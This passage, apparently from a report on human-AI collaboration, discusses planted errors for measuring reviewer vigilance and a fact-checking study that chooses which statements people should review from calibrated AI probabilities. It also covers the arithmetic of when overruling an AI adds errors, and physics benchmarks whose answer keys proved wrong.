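Planted errors take reviewers some time, but they let an organisation measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which neither a label nor a signature does. The clinic could also use them to test whether a label is working, by labelling a random half of the drafts and comparing the catch rates.

### Choosing which items people check

The procedures described so far ask people to review everything. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for deciding which cases need a person. They tested it on fact-checking, using true and false statements based on Wikipedia.

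Their method needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, two numbers matter:

- accuracy of the AI alone = x or 1 − x, whichever is larger
- V(x) = the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x

If V(x) is the larger number, a person should decide with the AI's help. Otherwise the AI should decide alone. The researchers don't need to know why people respond as they do, because V(x) already includes the effects of laziness, bias and outside knowledge. However, the researchers must assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which other cases the system decides alone.

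To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 Americans each check 30 statements in July 2024. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people and the AI did well on different statements:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability |
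|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added most when the AI rated a statement's probability of being true near the middle of the scale. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, they overruled it too often and would have done better to accept it. They also checked statements that the AI rated as certainly true less, spending about 40% less time on them than on those it rated at 50%.

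The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1. The radiologists showed the opposite pattern, giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

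The curve also shows that giving people the AI's exact probability was better in this experiment than giving them a vaguer one, although it reduced effort. With equal numbers of statements rated at 50% and 81%, people who see the exact figures are right 62% and 79% of the time, an average of 70.5%. If the system described both kinds as about 65% likely to be true, people would be right only about 67% of the time.

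In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on a new group. Each person checked eight statements under each arrangement. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided alone as taking no time.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
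| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its individual estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the clear cases raised accuracy and more than halved the human time. The last two rows hardly differ, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases for people to review, and helping people with those cases added little. Human review still improved accuracy, as the fourth arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but it took about 20 minutes of human time for each error avoided.

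The method predicted the accuracy of every arrangement to within two percentage points. Its clearest error was for people working without the AI, who did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The method may work less well where the person has information that the AI lacks or where a rare error is catastrophic, unless the designers change what they are trying to maximise. Calibrated probabilities are also harder to obtain for a long report than for a single statement.

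### When overruling the AI adds errors

When an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers have fewer to catch but just as many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 estimate of V(x) to predict how accurate people would be when working with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people saw Sol's probabilities and made the final decision on every statement, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%. The best predicted result was 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements and Sol deciding the rest. These predictions assume that people would treat Sol's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's.

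The arithmetic is simple if the reviewer replaces every answer that looks wrong, and always replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Review then reduces errors only when:

hit rate × share of answers that are wrong > false-alarm rate × share that are right

The reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example, who caught six of ten errors but flagged nine sound items, would fail this test and raise the total from 10 errors to 13. The reviewer who only became more suspicious because of the label would raise it to about 20. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who caught 60% of its errors would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.2% of sound items to reduce the total.

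A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help by overruling it only on decisive evidence, such as a patient's record that contradicts the draft. The reviewer can also flag a possible error for a second look instead of correcting it. A false alarm then takes time but need not add an error.

Expert reviewers face the same risk. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The physicists who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access, but the researchers first thought several of those 49 answers were wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the physicists corrected these, the AI's answer was right in every such case.

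If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The fact-checking study had a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the official classification and found that the classification was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Planted errors largely avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows what the passage said before.

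In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewing disputed answers first checked whether the question was clear and the reference solution correct. They then decided whether the AI had made a mistake or the grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer. A reviewer who doubts a total in an AI-assisted report could work in the same order, checking the source figures and their own addition before changing the report.
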